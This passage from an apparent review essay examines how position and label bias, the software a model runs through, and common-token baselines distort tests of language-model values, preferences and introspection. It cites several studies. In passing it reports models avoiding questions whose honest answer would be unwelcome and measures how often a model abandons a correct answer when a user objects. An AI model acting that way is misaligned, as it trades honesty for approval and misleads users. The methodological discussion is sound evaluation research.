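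Despite the name "position lock", the study's results also can't show whether Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek favoured the token "B" or its place in the list. The researchers changed which value each letter stood for, but they don't describe separately changing the order of the letters.

### The same model through different software

The researchers first tested the Claude models through Anthropic's command-line program for subscribers, and DeepSeek through a general program for running agents. They then repeated the test by calling the models directly through their makers' APIs, and again with reasoning enabled.

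| Model | Measure | Original software | Direct API | Direct API with reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Extremity | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Opus 4.8 | Share locked | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Sonnet 5 | Extremity | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Sonnet 5 | Share locked | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Extremity | 0.06 | – | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Share locked | 1.00 | – | 0.22 |

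DeepSeek has no middle result because it returned empty replies when it had no budget for reasoning.

Someone who tested Opus 4.8 only through the subscriber program would have reported a fairly neutral model. The direct API gave a score almost twice as high for the same model and dilemmas. This difference is also evidence against explaining the lock by how common "B" is in English or Korean text, since that frequency was the same in both tests. But the token prior could have changed, because it depends on the whole prompt, including any instructions the software adds.

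The large rise in extremity for the two Claude models came from the change of software, with reasoning off in both cases. Enabling reasoning further lowered the share of locked dilemmas but didn't raise extremity. Even at the maximum setting, Opus 4.8 used reasoning on only 17.6% of prompts. In a separate English test, Opus 5 used no reasoning at the two lowest settings and still had at most one locked dilemma. A lack of reasoning therefore doesn't always produce a lock, although it may have contributed to DeepSeek's, where the software and the reasoning setting changed together.

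The researchers tested whether the cause was the system prompt, the standing instructions that such software places before the user's text. Through the direct API, Opus 4.8 had refused to give a single letter in about a tenth of cases. Adding a typical system prompt for agents removed these refusals and shifted its average share of answers for a value by 17 percentage points. But it did not reproduce the results from the subscriber program, whose system prompt is not public, so the cause of that lock is still unknown.

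Won and his co-authors argue that models have no single true value to recover, because a model's choices depend on the conditions of the test. Opus 4.8's extremity through the direct API, for example, was 0.66 in Korean and 0.82 in English. They therefore don't present the scores with reasoning as the models' true values. They claim only that a score from a locked model is invalid, because it measures the letter, and that a score from a model that responds to content is valid for the conditions of that test.

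Clear disagreements between models are still informative. A model fully locked onto one letter has a P near 0.5, so it can't be clearly on the opposite side from another model. If two models are well away from 0.5 on opposite sides, the disagreement probably reflects content. GPT-5.5 and Grok 3 disagreed in this way on 10 of the 18 dilemmas, even after the researchers excluded cases where either model was within 10 percentage points of an even split. A lack of such disagreements is little evidence that models agree, because DeepSeek had none with any model while answering B nearly every time.

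### When averaging over orders works

A locked model may still have a preference that averaging hides, and *Self-Recognition in Language Models* includes a simple model of how this happens. Suppose the language model gives each of two options a score that varies randomly from one attempt to the next, and picks the higher one. The preferred option scores d points more on average, and whichever option is in the favoured place gets a bonus of β. If the random variation in each score follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, then

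P(picks the preferred option in the favoured place) = Φ((d + β)/√2)

P(picks the preferred option in the other place) = Φ((d − β)/√2)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The table shows the results for d = 1.

| Bonus β | Preferred option in favoured place | Preferred option in other place | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| 1 | 92% | 50% | 71% |
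| 4 | 99.98% | 1.7% | 50.8% |

With a bonus of 4, the preference almost disappears from the average. Asking once in each order works only when the model's preference is fairly strong, meaning that d is large compared with β.

When the bonus is large, the useful information is in the rare answers that go against the bias. In the last row, the model picks the option in the worse place about once in 60 attempts if it prefers that option, and about once in 5,000 if it doesn't. The test of value dilemmas collects 20 answers in each order, so even when the preferred option is in the worse place, there is a 71% chance that the model never picks it. If all forty answers are the same letter, the test has therefore failed to measure a preference that the model may still have.

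The study's data fit this account. The models had to identify which of several answers they had written. Claude 3 Opus usually favoured the last answer, but was more likely to be right when it picked the first. The bias also changed with the length and number of the answers. Gemini 1.0 Pro had no position bias with two answers but favoured the last one with three or five. An estimate from one set-up may therefore not apply to another.

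### Changing the labels and adding questions with a right answer

Repeating a test with several kinds of label helps show whether a fixed answer follows the label or its position. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, a study of short- and long-term preferences. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, 960 investment prompts, each offering a choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years.

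Some prompts included a deadline of one to five years, which only the six-month option could meet, so these prompts had a right answer even though the study was about preferences. The model picked the ten-year option 47% to 53% of the time. A closer analysis showed that its answers followed the options' positions, although the percentages alone look like uncertainty. Label format and reward size had practically no effect.

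The label result makes a pull toward one particular letter an unlikely explanation. It is weaker evidence against label effects in general, because formats such as A/B and 1/2 both have an obvious first label. Labels with no natural order, or with the order reversed, would be a stronger test. Brucks and Toubia's results are also a reason to check each model separately, since switching to symbols greatly increased GPT-4's position bias.

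When the prompts had no deadline, the same Qwen model kept its preference after the researchers swapped the options. A model can therefore pass a check for position bias on one kind of question and fail it on a closely related one. Rios-Sialer and colleagues ran the questionnaire on 29 other models, and only leading commercial ones, including the Claude family and GPT-5.4, chose an option that met the deadline at least 95% of the time.

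### Making models do the task they choose

When a model answers with only a letter, its choice has no consequences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose. In each trial the model saw two tasks, wrote A or B on the first line, and then started on the task it had chosen. In one experiment the tasks were questions to answer, mostly real ones from Quora. In another they were pieces of professional work, and the researchers cut off the models' responses after 300 tokens without warning them.

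Nearly every model liked "leisure" questions best of the ten categories. The researchers made these questions by letting the models write whatever they liked, then having a model invent questions that would lead to similar texts. Models also tended to avoid real estate work and questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome.

Having to do the task gives the choice a consequence, but the model still starts by writing one letter, which label and position bias can affect as before. The researchers put the tasks in random order and estimated the bias together with the preferences:

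log-odds of choosing the first task = α + (score of first task − score of second task)

Here α is the pull toward the first task, measured in Elo points, a scale from chess on which 400 points mean odds of ten to one. For Llama 3.3 70B, α was 964 points on professional tasks, or odds of 257 to 1 in favour of the first task when the model had no preference between the two. If the model preferred one task by 600 points, or about 32 to 1, it would still choose the other 89% of the time when the preferred task came second.

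The first task was always called A, so α combines the effects of label and position. But its direction often depended on the type of task. Mistral Large favoured the second question by 244 points and the first professional task by 716. The bias also reversed between task types for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The letters were always A and B, so the general frequency of "A" in text can't explain these reversals. Models that reason before answering had smaller biases on average, but this compares different models, not the same models with reasoning on and off.

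The correction assumes that α is the same for every pair of tasks in an experiment. If α varies, for example with the length of the descriptions, the random order should keep it from systematically favouring leisure questions over other kinds. The variation would mainly add noise and make preferences look weaker than they are.

Position bias is a greater threat to another of the study's findings, that more capable models have more consistent preferences. The researchers measured inconsistency by how often a model chose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. They calculated this from the raw choices, so a model that follows position will often look inconsistent. After they excluded models with strong position biases, the correlation between capability and inconsistency was still −0.60 for questions. For professional tasks it was only −0.25, which could easily be chance with 13 models. Wang and colleagues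 prefer the results for all the models, arguing that such choices are incoherent whatever their cause. Their argument is reasonable for predicting behaviour, but it doesn't distinguish an unstable preference from a tendency to pick the first task.

They also describe many of the preferences as emergent, because training objectives don't obviously explain them. They list the lack of a comparison with base models as a limitation, and without one we can't tell whether a preference was there before post-training. This matters most for the leisure questions, which the researchers built from the models' own free writing. The preference may partly be a tendency to choose questions whose answers the models were already likely to write. A small first check would be to give the same pairs of questions to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which West and Potts used in their study of random numbers.

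## Predicting one's own next word or character

Unlike a stated preference, a model's prediction of its own output can be checked. A researcher can ask a model what the second character or first word of its answer to some prompt would be, then compare the prediction with the actual answer. Researchers use such questions to test for introspection, meaning knowledge about itself that a model gets from its internal states and not from its training data. But a model could also pass by naming a character that many of its answers share.

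### A constructed test with the second character

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 short answers from a model, and the second character is "h" in 300 of them, as in "The", "This" or "What". The researcher then gives the model each prompt in a separate conversation and asks what the second character of its answer would be. A model that always says "h" is right 30% of the time without knowing anything about the individual answers. Guessing one of the 26 letters at random would be right less than 4% of the time, so a researcher who used that as the baseline would greatly overestimate the model's ability to predict its own answers.

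A better comparison is the most-common-response baseline, the score from giving the most frequent answer every time. Here it is 30%. A model can beat this baseline without self-knowledge if different kinds of prompt have different common answers. Suppose half the prompts ask for explanations and half ask for names:

| Second character | Explanations | Names | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | 50% | 10% | 30% |
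| a | 10% | 40% | 25% |

A model that predicts "h" for explanations and "a" for names scores 45%, and anyone who had seen a sample of the answers could match that score.

### Training a second model on the first one's answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used both this baseline and a stronger control with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models. For each prompt, they recorded a model's ordinary answer and extracted a property of it, such as its second character or whether it favoured a short-term option. They then trained the model to give that property when asked what it would do with the prompt, and tested it on sets of prompts that were not in the training data. A model could have been right just by guessing a common letter or word, since two of the paper's sample questions have the answers "h" and "The".

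The self-trained models scored above the most-common-response baseline, so they were not simply giving one fixed answer to each kind of question. This doesn't rule out subtler patterns like the one in the table. To test for those, the researchers trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's answers. The 70-billion-parameter Llama predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, averaged over several kinds of question. GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, reached 31.8%, although it was generally the more capable model.

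If "h" were common in Llama's answers, GPT-4o could have learned that from the examples. The comparison therefore controls for any pattern that a capable outside model would pick up from the same data. GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off as the researchers added examples, so the gap is probably not due to a shortage of data. The gap also can't come just from Llama's answers being repetitive, because repetitive answers are easier for both models to predict.

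A model trained to predict its own behaviour might only be repeating examples it had memorised. Binder and colleagues therefore trained such a model further to change its behaviour, without telling it about the change. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour better than its old, which is hard to explain by memorisation.

The ability was narrow, as the models did poorly at predicting the third word of an answer or properties of long answers. In the conference version of the paper, Binder and colleagues (2025) say they studied one specific capability, access to facts about oneself, and distinguish it from broader kinds of introspection such as emotional awareness.

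Besides differing in their access to Llama's internal states, Llama and GPT-4o came from different developers and had different training data. When Llama has to predict how it would continue a prompt, the continuation to which it assigns a high probability is naturally close to the one it would write. GPT-4o starts from its own probabilities and has to unlearn them. A model very similar to Llama might have had much the same advantage as Llama.

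### Reports compared with word probabilities

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) designed a test to address that problem. They used 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, without extra training. Some pairs of models were nearly identical, such as two copies of the same OLMo model trained from different random seeds.

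For each item, the researchers measured a model's preference between two words in two ways:

1. The direct measure is the difference between the log-probabilities that the model gives to the two words after the same opening text.
2. The reported measure comes from a question about which word is the better continuation, with the words numbered 1 and 2. It is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two numbers, averaged over both orders of the words.

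If model A can introspect, its reports should follow its own direct preferences more closely than they follow model B's, even when A and B are very alike. In simplified form, the analysis was

r(A's reports, B's probabilities) = a + b · similarity(A, B) + c · [A and B are the same model]

Here r is the correlation across items, and similarity is the correlation between the two models' direct measures. The last term applies only when a model is compared with itself. If models introspect, c should be above zero. If they are only better at matching similar models, b should be above zero but c should not.

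Song and colleagues found the second pattern. They used four sets of 1,000 items, drawn from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. In all four, more similar models matched each other better, but there was no extra benefit when the two models were the same. An experiment on grammar, in which the models compared whole sentences, gave the same result. In the nonsense and random sets, the two candidate words were equally common in text, so word frequency could not explain any match between reports and probabilities.

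The evidence against introspection is weaker than one might expect from the number of models tested. In the grammar experiment, a model's reports never correlated above 0.25 with its own probabilities, which leaves little room for a difference between self and twin. The models were also near ceiling on the Wikipedia and news items. Only a model compared with itself has a similarity of exactly 1, so the estimate of c depends on b being constant across the whole similarity scale. If the benefit of similarity levels off among near-identical models, the straight line will overestimate how well a model should match itself and could hide a small real advantage.

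Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might show introspection in another setting. They suggest that Binder and colleagues got a positive result because they trained their models to predict themselves and did not control for how similar the models were. The two studies are compatible if training can teach a model to use information that it leaves out of its reports before training, or if the advantage that Binder and colleagues found came from similarity between models.

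### The first, second and third words of an answer

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents Introspect-Bench, a benchmark that includes a word-prediction task with 200 items. The prompts are open-ended creative writing requests. The model must name the first, second or third word it would write at temperature 0, without reasoning beforehand. The answer counts as correct only if it matches the word the model actually writes, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

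Scores ranged from 38.2% for Hermes 4 405B to 60.4% for Llama 3.3 70B, with GPT-4o at 55.8%. The researchers don't report a most-common-word baseline, so it is hard to tell how good these scores are. If a model begins half its answers with "The", it can get half of the first-word questions right by always guessing "The". Exact-match scoring doesn't prevent this. The prompt also gives "The" as its example of a correctly formatted reply, so a model that copied the example would sometimes be right.

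Naphade and colleagues tried to exclude stock answers. They compared the full responses of 11 models, using a measure of similarity in meaning, and concluded that the responses were diverse. But 11 different stories can all begin with "The" or "Once". The relevant check is how often each word occurs in the position the model has to predict.

The main control was to have other models predict the same answers. Models generally predicted their own answers better than other models did (p = 0.021 across all the benchmark's tasks combined). Unlike GPT-4o in the earlier experiment, these other models were not trained on the target's answers, so they could not learn its favourite words.

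Suppose model A begins 50% of its stories with "The" and 10% with "Once", while model B does the reverse. When asked to predict a story's opening word, each model always names the one it uses most often. Each is then right about 50% of its own stories and 10% of the other's. Both appear to have a 40-point advantage in self-knowledge, but the gap comes entirely from the difference between their token priors, and neither has predicted anything about a particular story.

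First-word questions have a further weakness, because a model that ignores the request for a prediction and starts its story will still give the right word. Second and third words are harder to get right this way, but the published scores combine all three positions.

For a small experiment in the same paper, Naphade and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with words from a random list of 50. They then asked it what its first or second word would be, a question absent from the training, and limited its reply to the same 50 words. The model had become better at naming the word it had learned to write. They see this as a possible origin of introspection in current models, but the improvement would also occur if the question about the first word simply triggered the same word as the original prompt.

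A fairer score for the word task would compare each model's accuracy with that of always guessing its most common word at each position. It would also report accuracy separately for the cases in which the model wrote a different word, where that fixed guess scores zero.

### Default guesses about internal states

Models can fall back on a stock word even when a self-knowledge test allows many possible answers. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, shifted the internal activity of two large open models in a direction associated with a concept such as "bread", then asked each model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. Qwen3-235B often detected that something had happened but named the wrong concept. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama 3.1 405B's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%.

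Qwen gave "apple" a probability of 97% after "Name a word", but only 2.4% after "Pick a random word". General word frequency is a poor explanation for this default answer, since "apple" makes up only 0.003% of the words in a large collection of film subtitles. With the full test prompt and no injection, the probability never rose above 0.014% at any layer, so that prompt alone did not reveal the default.

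The default could hardly inflate the model's score, because always guessing the same one of the 821 concepts would be right about 0.1% of the time. Always guessing "h" could inflate a score much more, because a handful of characters account for a large share of answers.

### What similar models can still explain

When models share a distribution, a model's self-prediction can be accurate without being specific to that model. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this in *Strangers to Themselves* with rates of behaviour, such as how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user objects. They used nine evaluations and 12 model configurations, including three leading models with and without reasoning. The table shows how well different sources predicted the situations in which a given model would show more of a behaviour.

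| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", shown the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, shown the same questions, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

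Averaging the answers of many models reduces noise, which may account for some of the 0.35. But each individual model's answers correlated with its own behaviour only 0.02 more strongly than with other models' behaviour. A researcher who saw only the 0.24 might take it for modest self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models were mostly drawing on a general theory of how AI assistants behave.

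Repetitions of the second-model control have given mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) applied it to predictions of how a model's answers would change with the prompt. It trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other, and the model trained on the other's behaviour did just as well. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent own-model advantage either. Qwen explained Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, though an own-model advantage appeared on one task for another pair of models.

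*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behaviour were more useful for predicting it than explanations by other models, even when those models were stronger. This held in every model family tested. But the other explanations came from different families, so the result doesn't show whether a closely related model could have explained the behaviour equally well.

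The strongest case for self-knowledge is the gap between Llama's 48.5% and GPT-4o's 31.8%, because GPT-4o had the chance to learn Llama's common answers and still scored well below it. A common letter can't explain that gap, but it can be explained if a model's guesses resemble its own ordinary output. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than other models are, but attributes this to access to their own learned abstractions and does not treat it as evidence that models are explicitly aware of how they process text. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a model could succeed by simulating its own answer and reading off the second character. That would use information an outsider lacks, but it would not require the model to monitor its own internal states.

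The experiment would be more decisive with two copies of an open model that differ only in their random starting point. A researcher could train both on the first copy's answers, then compare how well each predicts the second character of the first copy's answers. If the second copy did as well as the first, the similarity between them would be enough to explain the advantage. If the first copy still did better, especially on answers without its usual "h", neither a common character nor a shared distribution would fully explain the result.
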